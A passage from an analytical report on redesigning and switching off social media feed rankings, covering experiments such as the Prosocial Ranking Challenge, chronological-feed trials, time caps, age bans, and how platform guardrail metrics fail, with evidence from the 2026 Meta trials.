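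*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds whose specifications came from interviews with participants about what they wanted to see. These feeds had about a quarter fewer posts that participants disliked than the baseline, and over 10 per cent more that they approved of. When participants filled in a structured specification by hand instead, they rated the resulting feeds no better than the baseline. This is a reason to expect more from Meta's free-text box than from another page of switches, if people can be persuaded to write in it. Attendees at the 2024 workshop doubted that they would, because so few people use even a simple button.

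### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent trial of new objectives is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X by Stray and colleagues. Their browser extension reordered, removed or added posts among the top 30 to 50 items each platform was about to show. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. The table gives each alternative's effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

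| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
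| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Only Diverse Approval is bridging in the sense shown in the bus-route table, although it relied on a model's predictions of both sides' approval. The two "Uprank" rankings scored the wording of posts.

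Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so the 1.5-degree fall is equal to about two and a half years' growth. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off, while a platform can leave a ranking in place.

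The result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and testing ten outcomes at the 5 per cent level would produce half a false positive on average if none of the rankings had any effect. All five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, but they shared one control group, so a chance rise in polarisation there would have made all five look effective. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The best support comes from a separate experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which demoting hostile posts on X had a similar effect of 2.1 degrees.

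The experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve. It did not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave creators no reason to post anything different. The platforms' engagement rankings also still chose which items the extension received, so two of the five rankings could only reorder items already selected for engagement.

The slightly worse experience users reported came mainly from Add News (−0.068 standard deviations) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones did not significantly worsen users' experience, which makes it the better candidate for a platform to try. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that experience worsened because nobody had tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because news about the other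 side is "a downer". Some of the team are now building open-source versions for Bluesky and related apps.

### Aspirational answers

People may say they want documentaries but watch slapstick clips instead. If so, a feed built on stated preferences will reflect their aspirations but bore them. *CLEAR* (2026) offers some evidence from Instagram Reels, where the system matches videos to interests users have declared. People spent 10 per cent less time on each of these videos than on other recommendations, and the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher.

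The same people liked 11.55 per cent of the matched videos and 9.90 per cent of the others. When they used the controls, they gave 6.44 positive taps for each negative one on matched videos, compared with 2.95 on the rest. The feed people asked for seems to have held their attention less but won more approval, although the comparison is not an experiment and the matched videos may differ in length or subject.

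The effect of a moderate bias is also small. Suppose viewers of the one-dial feed are a little ashamed of sensational clips, so that their survey answers equal value minus 4p. A platform that maximises the answers then chooses p = 0.15 instead of 0.25, and value falls from 11.25 to 11.05. Asking about a particular video just after it ends should reduce this shame, because the viewer is judging a real experience. It will not remove every bias. Milli and colleagues found that re-ranking by stated preference kept insults aimed at the reader's opponents.

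### Sparse answers

A large platform shows billions of items a day but gets only thousands of survey answers. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that the answers are noisy and that frequent questions annoy people, so companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not to rank items.

Platforms usually predict how satisfied users will say they are with a video, and these predictions are more useful for raising average satisfaction than for judging a single video. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions will get real answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. A platform can therefore raise average satisfaction with a poor model, but it should not rely on that model to keep a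 particular video away from a particular child.

Survey answers are scarcer than clicks but represent quiet users better, because a small minority of users produces most engagement, while a random survey is as likely to reach a quiet user as an active one. Several platforms at the workshop found that the same model did better on some subjects than others, for instance on cats than on politics. The remedy is to ask more survey questions about the subjects where it does badly.

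### A new proxy

Goodhart's law applies to survey answers as much as to watch time. Creators will learn what earns five-star ratings, and some will ask viewers for them. In the one-dial feed, the loss of value depends on the size of the error in the answers. If viewers overrate sensational clips so that their answers equal value plus 4p, the platform chooses p = 0.35 and value is again 11.05. If the answers equal value plus 20p, it chooses p = 0.75 and value drops to 6.25. That is better than the zero users get when the platform maximises watch time, but it does not repair the feed.

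A redesigned system still needs guardrails. The platform should check the new ranking with a different question from the one it trains on, and hold back some answers to the training question to test the model's predictions. It should also monitor who chooses the question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "Is this good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Publishing the question and the reasons for choosing it would make that harder.

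### The cost in revenue

Moving the one-dial feed from p = 1 to p = 0.30 cuts viewing by 28 per cent, from 50 minutes to 36. To make up the loss through retention, the platform would need 39 per cent more daily users. No real platform starts from a wholly sensational feed, and the measured losses are far smaller. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit, and rose on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform's current ranking need not be the best for its own business, let alone for society.

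Published successes, however, probably make redesign look more successful than it is. Meta announced the Reels survey model after engagement and retention had risen, and companies have little reason to write about a ranking that was better for users but lost money and never launched. A result like the 10 per cent drop in viewing time on matched Reels would end most experiments if watch time were the success metric, whatever people said about the videos. YouTube kept its 2012 switch despite a 20 per cent fall in views because its managers had already decided that views were the wrong thing to count. A company that wants a redesign to last needs to decide in advance how much viewing it will give up, and for how long.

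## Switching off the ranking or the service

Much of the appeal of switching something off is that, unlike a redesign, it does not take months to build or depend on some measure of what users value. Some advocates want a platform to replace its personalised ranking with a chronological feed or to cap the time users spend. Others advise individuals to leave, or want the service closed to a whole group, such as children under 16.

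In the one-dial feed, with the ranking off and no sensational items, people watch for 30 minutes and get 10 points of value. This is better than a feed that is three-quarters sensational (6.25 points) and slightly worse than the best ranked feed (11.25). Closing the service gives them 0 points, so closure never leaves anyone better off. But these figures assume that the accounts people follow post nothing sensational, and that people have nothing better to do with their time.

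### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of a chronological feed, which ran for three months around the 2020 American election. The researchers moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left the others on the platforms' own rankings. Meta took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over what they published.

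People used the platforms less without the ranking. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average American monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Switching the ranking off therefore cut daily time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). The volunteers in both groups were unusually heavy users.

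The table gives the average share of the feed that each kind of content made up, and how the chronological feed changed it.

| Content | Facebook: share | Facebook: change | Instagram: share | Instagram: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed showed less uncivil content but more unreliable content, probably because a platform's ranking contains demotions as well as engagement weights, and switching it off removes both. The one-dial feed cannot represent this result because it has only a single sensational share. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most, since an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty places and a friend who posts once gets one.

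Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The project's leaders offered several possible explanations, including that three months was too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, and that people also get information elsewhere.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds but left the ranking on. Removing reshares reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, whereas the chronological feed had increased it. It also more than halved the share of political news, and participants knew less about the news as a result. Still, a platform trying to reduce unreliable content would have done better to remove reshares than to switch off the ranking.

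### The emergency changes of 2020

The comparison group in the Facebook experiment had the usual ranking for only part of the study, because Meta made temporary "break-glass" changes after the election to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 of these changes during the experiment, none of which the 2023 article reported. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the study. They argue that readers of the 2023 article could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

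Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism together with an editorial and a letter from the original researchers. Their 2023 article had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes but the researchers had not discussed the subject widely.

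The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but probably does not reverse it. If the emergency changes cut such content by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the emergency ranking would have shown 76 untrustworthy posts for every 100 shown by the ordinary ranking. The chronological feed showed 68.8 per cent more than the emergency ranking, or about 128, so it would still have shown 28 per cent more than the ordinary ranking. This calculation favours the critics, because the changes came in only partway through the experiment. It also treats two different measures of untrustworthiness as equivalent. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have distorted their own estimate.

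The episode is also evidence that a platform can change its ranking quickly in an emergency without switching it off. The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had, so nobody outside Meta can say which of them worked.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Facebook experiment tested only what happens when people lose a ranking they have had for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people gain one. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

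The table gives effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

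Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off did not move opinions back. The comparison for switching off had about three times as many participants as the one for switching on, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference.

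Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is partly whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people new to it began to follow conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those accounts in a chronological feed, so a ranking can keep influencing what people see after the platform turns it off. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

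The mechanism is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. They may also react differently to the same posts. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The content changed substantially in either case. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one, while entertainment accounts supplied 42.4 per cent and 51.6 per cent respectively. A user who switches the ranking off therefore sees much more news, but also still follows every account the ranking led them to follow. A platform that offers the switch should also invite people to review the accounts they follow. Braghieri and colleagues' experiment on Facebook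 suggests that many would change them considerably if prompted.

Switching the ranking on or off did not affect well-being. The experiment lasted only seven weeks and used a general measure of well-being, so a slow effect or an effect on a small group remains possible. But the results don't support switching off the ranking to improve users' mental health.

### A switch that few people use

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer every user an unpersonalised feed. Only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, a European Commission official told POLITICO in November 2026, as reported in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság (*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok*, 2026). If the unpersonalised feed halved the harm to each person who chose it, the total harm to users would fall by about 0.1 per cent.

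The low figure does not show that 99.8 per cent of people are happy with the ranking. Defaults affect what people choose, as they did with Instagram's like counts, which far more people left hidden when that was the default than chose to hide when it was not. X's chronological feed was one tab away from the ranked one, which may help to explain why 24 per cent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using it. The alternative also matters, because a TikTok feed without personalisation loses much of what people came for. To learn how many people would accept such a feed, TikTok would have to make it the default for a random group and count how many switched back.

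Moehring and colleagues describe the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or unpersonalised ones as false, because many better rankings are possible. A platform can also switch off one part of the ranking. Among other changes, the Commission suggested in November that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, according to Gulf News' *EU warns TikTok to revamp 'For You' feed over harmful algorithm risks*. That would address the problem Jamie and colleagues found using test accounts that lingered on mental-health videos. People who never tap anything would probably get duller recommendations, so TikTok could first try the change on sensitive subjects only.

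### Limiting time

A time cap limits how long people are exposed to the ranking without changing the ranking itself. Most existing caps are reminders. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's time-management tools do not work well because people can easily dismiss them, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). It also found that parental controls take time and skill to set up, and it suggested effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok has since agreed to time limits for teenagers in a settlement with Alabama.

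The model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows a different weakness in a cap that nobody can dismiss. As before, a person wants five videos on average, gains 2 points from each of them and loses 1 point on each unwanted video. The content's moreishness is m. The table extends the model to visits that end after a fixed number of videos. The last row instead has a pause after every fifth video, when the reflective side decides whether to continue.

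| Rule | Gain with m = 0 | Gain with m = 0.8 | Gain with m = 10/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Stop after 5 videos | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Stop after 7 videos | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Stop after 10 videos | 8.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Pause after every 5 videos | 10 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The same cap helps some people and hurts others. When videos are very moreish, a cap of seven raises the gain from 0 to 5.6, but for someone who can stop unaided, it cuts the gain from 10 to 7.9. With m = 0.8, a cap of five does slightly more harm than good. Five is the average number of videos the person wants, but on many visits they want more.

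The pause does better than any cap in the table because it ends the visits that have gone on too long without shortening the others. This result depends on the reflective side making the decision. If people swipe a reminder away as automatically as they swipe to the next video, the pause changes nothing and the gains are the same as in the first row. A platform can test this by asking people, some time after a pause, whether they are glad they continued. The share of people who dismiss the reminder is a poor measure on its own, since those who still want to watch should dismiss it.

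The model also doesn't include what users do after they reach the limit. Someone stopped after seven videos may reopen the app or switch to a competitor's. A platform that tests a limit should therefore measure users' total use over the day and, if they agree, their use of other apps.

### What the time is worth elsewhere

Closing the service gives a value of 0 only if the time it frees is worthless. Suppose each minute away from the feed is worth r points. The table compares several feeds over 50 minutes, the time people spend on the most sensational one, and includes the value of any time each feed leaves free.

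| Option | Minutes on the feed | Total with r = 0 | Total with r = 0.2 | Total with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly sensational feed | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters sensational | 45 | 6.25 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Best ranked feed (p = 0.25) | 35 | 11.25 | 14.25 | 17.25 |
| Unranked feed | 30 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| No service | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

With r = 0.2, having no service is better than the feed that is three-quarters sensational but worse than the other two repairs. With r = 0.4, it is better than every other option in the table. Whether someone should leave therefore depends as much on their alternatives as on the feed. At two in the morning, r is high for a teenager who would otherwise be asleep. For someone who is housebound and whose friends are all online, r may be close to zero or negative.

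Deactivation experiments pay a random group to leave a platform for some weeks and compare them with people who stay. If the leavers feel better, their other uses of the time were on average worth more to them than the service was. The opposite result means the service was worth more to them, even if its ranking did some harm. Researchers also have to find out how the leavers spent the time, because switching from Facebook to another engagement-ranked feed provides little evidence about life without one.

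Leaving a platform altogether can also change political outcomes that a chronological feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation during the 2020 election lowered participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving works differently because it also removes posts from the accounts people have come to follow. If they are right, a null result from a chronological feed does not prove that the platform has no political effect.

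These experiments are a limited guide to what would happen if a service closed. They recruit people who are willing to leave for the sum on offer, which excludes those who value the service most. Being paid and knowing that the break will end may make the break easier to enjoy. Most importantly, the participants' friends stay on the service, which they could not do if it closed.

### The collective trap

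A person can prefer to stay on a platform and also wish that it did not exist. A teenager who quits an app that the whole class uses loses touch with the class, but if everyone quit together, the class would make its plans some other way. Economists call this a collective trap because each person is better off staying while the others stay, even though all of them would prefer to leave together.

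In this example with invented numbers, s is the share of a pupil's classmates who use the app. Using it is worth 4s points to the pupil, because the app is worth nothing if no classmates are on it. Being off it is worth 6 − 9s points, because life without the app is pleasant when few classmates use it but gets worse as more of them join.

| Classmates still on the app | Value of being on it | Value of being off it |
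|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | −3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

Each pupil has 4 points when everyone is on the app, and a pupil who leaves alone drops to −3, so nobody leaves. If everyone were off it, each would have 6 points and no reason to return alone. A deactivation experiment on single pupils would measure a loss of 7 points from leaving, even though closing the app to the whole class would give each pupil 2 more points. High retention would be equally misleading, because these pupils use the app every day but would prefer that nobody had it.

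The trap is an argument for acting on groups, but it also shows how such action can fail. If half the class evades a ban, everyone is worse off, because pupils who obey get 1.5 points and those who evade it get 2, down from 4 before the ban. Pupils who obey are better off than before only if fewer than about 22 per cent of their classmates stay on the service. But once fewer than about 46 per cent stay, each remaining user would do better to leave, so the rest may then leave on their own.

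Researchers can test whether a real platform is a trap by asking users how much money they would need to quit by themselves, and then how much they would need, or would pay, for everyone in their group to quit. Someone who is trapped would want payment to quit alone but would pay for the whole group to quit. The answers are hypothetical unless the researchers can carry out the choice. They may also depend on the group, since an app that traps a school class may be very useful to people with a rare illness who live far apart. An operator could look for evidence of a trap before anyone imposes a ban, and could weaken the trap by making it easy for people outside the app to contact its users.

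### Closing the service to an age group

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Gulf News reports that the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. Both measures apply to whole groups, an approach that the collective trap argument supports.

Evaluators should judge such a rule by the share of children still using the service, which they have to get from surveys or from activity logs on the children's phones. The number of accounts a platform closes is a poor measure, because a child can open another with a false birth date, use a parent's account or watch some services without logging in. In the example above, a fall from 100 to 50 per cent would leave everybody worse off, even though it is a large reduction. Evaluators should therefore report the share by school or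 friendship group as well as nationally. A national figure of 30 per cent could mean that a few children in every class still use the service, or that children at some schools have all stopped while those at others ignore the rule.

To measure effects on sleep or distress, an evaluator also needs a comparison group. Children just above the age limit could serve, but the ban affects them too because many of their friends are below it. If the ban improves the lives of both 15- and 16-year-olds, the difference between them will be smaller than the true effect. Comparing children of the same age before and after the ban avoids this problem but cannot separate the ban's effects from those of anything else that changed that year. Introducing the ban in some regions first would leave whole regions as a holdout group, but a national law with a single starting date rules this out.

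The evaluation should look separately at children who evade the age limit. A 14-year-old who claims to be 25 may lose whatever protections the platform gives to minors. Saffari and Pierri saw no such protection in their French TikTok feeds, so the loss might be small on TikTok, but it would be larger on a service whose protections work. Children who obey the limit may move to smaller apps with weaker moderation. The evaluation should count harm to children wherever it happens, since a platform's own figures will improve as soon as the children leave.

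### When to switch off while building a fix

A temporary shutdown is easiest to justify when the fallback is better for most users than the current feed. In the one-dial feed, a platform at p = 0.75 gives people 6.25 points and would give them 10 with the ranking off. Its only reason to keep the ranking on while engineers build a better one is the 15 minutes of watch time it would otherwise lose.

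The decision is harder when a feed serves most people well and a few very badly. Suppose a platform has a million minors, and its ranking gives most of them a good feed worth 11.25 points a day but fills the feeds of 5,000 of them with videos about despair. Switching the ranking off would stop this for 4,500 of the 5,000, and would lower the value of each of the other minors' feeds by 1.25 points a day, or about 1.24 million points in all. Switching it off is worth doing if a feed full of such videos does a child more than about 280 points of harm a day, which is 25 times the value of a good feed. Many people would say that videos encouraging suicide do that much harm.

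But if the platform can identify the 5,000 accounts, it can switch off the ranking for those alone, with almost no effect on anyone else. The case for a wider shutdown is therefore strongest when the harm is severe or irreversible and the platform cannot yet tell whom it affects. The case is weaker when a narrower measure, such as disabling autoplay at night or ignoring viewing time on sensitive subjects, would be ready just as soon.

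A platform needs to test its fallback feed before an emergency. On Facebook in 2020, switching to a chronological feed during a wave of false election claims would have shown people more content from untrustworthy sources. A platform can keep a small random group of users on the fallback feed all year to learn in advance which harms the switch reduces and which it increases. The fallback should also keep the filters for rule-breaking content, which do not depend on predicted engagement.

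Closing the whole service needs a stronger reason than switching off the ranking, because it also cuts people off from friends and sources of help. Closure makes sense when the harm would continue with the ranking off and the platform cannot isolate the feature responsible. For example, most of the unwanted sexual advances reported in Instagram's 2021 survey came through direct messages, so a platform with that problem should first stop strangers from messaging minors. If it cannot do that reliably, it is defensible to close the service to minors until it can.

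A temporary measure also needs a condition for ending it, fixed at the start. Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees have said the company withdrew its break-glass changes for the sake of growth. The condition should compare the repaired ranking with the fallback as well as with the old ranking. If 8 per cent of users had an upsetting week under the old ranking and 6 per cent have one under the fallback, a repaired ranking at 7 per cent would be better than the old ranking but would upset one more user in a hundred than the fallback does.

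## How guardrails fail in practice

Guardrails, including conditions for ending a temporary shutdown, fail when the platform measures the wrong harm or its managers do not keep to what they agreed. The platform's routine reports can look healthy throughout, so someone has to check other evidence, such as a holdout, human ratings or the record of past decisions.

### Harm that the metric leaves out

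In the one-dial feed, value to the user is 10 + 10p − 20p², where p is the share of the feed that is sensational. Suppose the guardrail metric counts only half the harm in the last term, perhaps because it measures upsetting videos but not lost sleep. The metric then equals 10 + 10p − 10p².

| Sensational share p | Watch time (minutes) | Guardrail metric | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
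| 0.25 | 35 | 11.875 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 11.875 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Every possible feed meets a floor of 10 on this metric, so the platform raises p to 1 and passes the guardrail with a feed that gives users no value. A stricter floor helps only to a limited extent, because the metric is 11.875 at both p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and a platform that wants watch time will choose 0.75. Even the highest floor that any feed can meet, 12.5, puts p at 0.5, where the value to users is only 10.

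To detect the lost sleep, which even a more accurate count of upsetting videos would miss, the platform needs a broader measure that no team is trying to improve. For example, it could give a small random group a much milder feed for several months, then ask them and a comparison group about sleep, school, mood and regret. If the milder feed helped in ways the guardrail metric did not register, the platform should add a separate guardrail for the harm it missed.

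A guardrail metric can also leave out people it is meant to protect. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting and checking users suspected of being under 13, according to Fortune (2026). If a ten-year-old registers as an adult and nobody checks, a guardrail for minors does not cover that child.

The choice of denominator can do as much damage. In 2021 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that more than 90 per cent of the users who turned on Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, kept it on. Boise State Public Radio's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document put the share of teenagers who used the feature at one point at 1.8 per cent. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of the users who turned the reminder on and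 the second is a share of all teenagers. Béjar, quoted in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), wants Meta measured "on effectiveness, not effort". For a reminder, that would mean comparing late-night use among all teenagers offered it with use among similar teenagers who were not.

### Small losses that add up

Small losses can add up even when every launch passes its guardrail. Suppose a platform blocks any launch that might lower the share of users who call their time well spent by more than 0.5 per cent in relative terms. It sizes each test so that a change with no effect on that share has an 80 per cent chance of passing. A change that actually lowers the share by 0.2 per cent then passes about 44 per cent of the time. After 50 such changes have launched, the share is 9.5 per cent lower (0.998⁵⁰ = 0.905). The tests don't measure this total loss because each compares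 the new version with the current feed, which already includes the earlier losses.

Adding up the test results would greatly understate the damage. A harmful change is more likely to pass when chance makes it look better than it is, so the 50 passed tests would show an average loss of only about 0.02 per cent each, or 1 per cent in total. A long holdout would show a loss nearly ten times as large. Such a gap between the launch records and the holdout is the clearest sign of accumulated loss.

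A shared budget limits the total. The company might allow all its teams together to lower the share by 1 per cent a year, measured from the level on 1 January. Once they have used that up, a team can launch a change that lowers the share only alongside another that makes up the loss. To avoid the bias in the test results, the company should keep a small random group off each change for a few weeks after the decision and count the loss in this new data against the budget. These estimates will be noisy, so the holdout remains the final check on the total.

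The budget gives teams a reason to launch high-loss changes early in the year, before others use up the allowance. Dividing the budget by quarter would help, as would asking each team what users gained in return for the loss.

### A minority hidden in the average

Suppose a tenth of a platform's users are teenagers. Videos about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders make up 5 in every 1,000 videos they watch and 2 in every 1,000 that adults watch. If everyone watches the same amount, the overall rate is 2.3 per 1,000. A new ranking doubles the teenagers' rate to 10 and cuts the adults' to 1.4. The overall rate falls to 2.26, so a guardrail on the overall rate shows a small improvement.

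The ratio between the teenagers' and adults' starting rates comes from Instagram. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* describes a 2023 staff presentation indicating that the audience for this content was two and a half times bigger among teenagers than adults. Teenagers also viewed, at 1.5 times the adult rate, content that Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them. A company lawyer told the staff to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's exposure to them, according to messages shown in court.

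Mosseri testified that he had not known of this and was not trying to encourage his team to hide anything. He understood the lawyers' role as checking that documents were accurate. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said the instruction had surprised him. But he said he was allowed to report the figures orally, and that reports linked in the presentation contained them. He also called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's separate teen accounts. If he is right, the figures reached the leadership. Still, a guardrail should not depend on someone remembering to mention a number, so the testing software should send each group's figures directly to whoever approves the launch.

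Breaking results down by age will not reveal harm to every minority. People recovering from an eating disorder, for example, are in every age group, and the platform usually does not know who they are. To protect them, it should also compare the most exposed 1 per cent of users in each test group. Checking every possible group would produce many false alarms, so the platform should fix a short list in advance. If some other group appears to suffer, the team can run a second test on new users before drawing a conclusion.

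### Creators who learn the guardrail

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 views are of harmful videos, and the guardrail's classifier detects nine of them. Creators notice that they lose viewers when they use certain words, so they replace "suicide" with a code word or move it from the caption into the picture. The classifier now detects only five. The guardrail metric falls from 9 to 5 per 1,000 views, an apparent improvement of 44 per cent, although people see as many harmful videos as before. If the ranking system uses the same classifier to demote videos, people will see more harmful ones, because it will no longer demote those that are disguised.

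One warning sign is a metric that falls while users report as many bad experiences as before. Another is a large number of videos scoring just below the classifier's threshold, which suggests that creators are adjusting their videos until they pass. The platform can also check the classifier directly by asking people to rate a random sample of views, including those it labelled harmless. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 harmful views, enough to distinguish a classifier that detects 90 of them from one that detects 50.

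Retraining the classifier on these ratings works until creators adapt again. A longer-lasting fix is to use the human ratings as the guardrail metric and the classifier only for demotion, because well-briefed raters will soon recognise a code word that the classifier misses. The platform can then publish its demotion rules for outsiders to challenge without making the guardrail metric much easier to game.

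### Limits that move after the result

A team that sees a guardrail fail may decide that the margin was too strict. Suppose the new ranking in the survey test, with 227,500 answers in each group, really increases the share of users who have an upsetting week by 0.3 percentage points. With the planned margin of 0.2 points, the ranking would pass about 2 times in 1,000. If the team is willing to raise the margin to 0.4 points after seeing the result, it would pass about one time in three.

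A team can get the same result without changing the margin by discarding the first week as unrepresentative, leaving out a country where the survey "behaved oddly", or switching to a different survey question. Each choice may have a good reason, so a single case is hard to judge. Over many launches, an auditor can compare the analyses with the plans and count how often departures from the plan helped a change to pass. If nearly all of them did, the stated reasons are probably excuses.

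The fix is to store the plan where the team cannot edit it and have software apply the rule. If the team still thinks the margin was wrong, it can set a new one for the next test and collect new data.

A vague limit is easier to shift because nobody can tell exactly when someone has crossed it. Mosseri testified in February 2026 that Instagram had tried to allow only beauty filters whose effects people could recreate with makeup. "In practice, we had trouble defining that line," he said, according to Rolling Stone India. A rule this vague could not have prevented anyone from loosening a threshold after seeing a result, though his testimony does not show that anyone did so.

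### Managers who overrule the guardrail

The dispute over those filters is one of two documented cases from the 2026 trials in which Meta's managers rejected advice from well-being staff. In 2019 Instagram was deciding whether to lift a ban on filters that mimicked plastic surgery. Its policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban while they gathered more data on potential harm, according to emails described in The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026). Mosseri and Mark Zuckerberg preferred to lift it.

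Zuckerberg testified that he did not think there was enough evidence of harm and that he had a "high bar" for blocking tools in ways that limit people's expression (Education Week, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer responded that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns. Zuckerberg also said that Meta should neither make such filters nor recommend them (CBS News).

The disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. The teams wanted to keep the ban on the filters until they knew more, as in a non-inferiority test, while Zuckerberg wanted evidence of harm before restricting anything. By lifting the ban, the company put the burden on the people worried about the filters.

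In the second case, George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that his team wanted the Take a Break reminder on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. According to MLex (2026), the team then narrowed its proposal to 13-year-olds who were just joining and still did not get approval. Volichenko said that leaders feared having to explain a large fall in these metrics to their own superiors.

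Meta answered that the reminder had been unpopular and that the company had since fixed the problem. "Most teens didn't want it," Mosseri testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), and Instagram went ahead with it anyway. He called the low early uptake "entirely moot" because Instagram made the reminder the default for teen accounts in late 2024, and said it was one of many safety features. A lawyer for the states pointed out that Instagram changed the default only after they had sued in 2023. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled the case on 26 August, before the jury ruled on any of this, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing.

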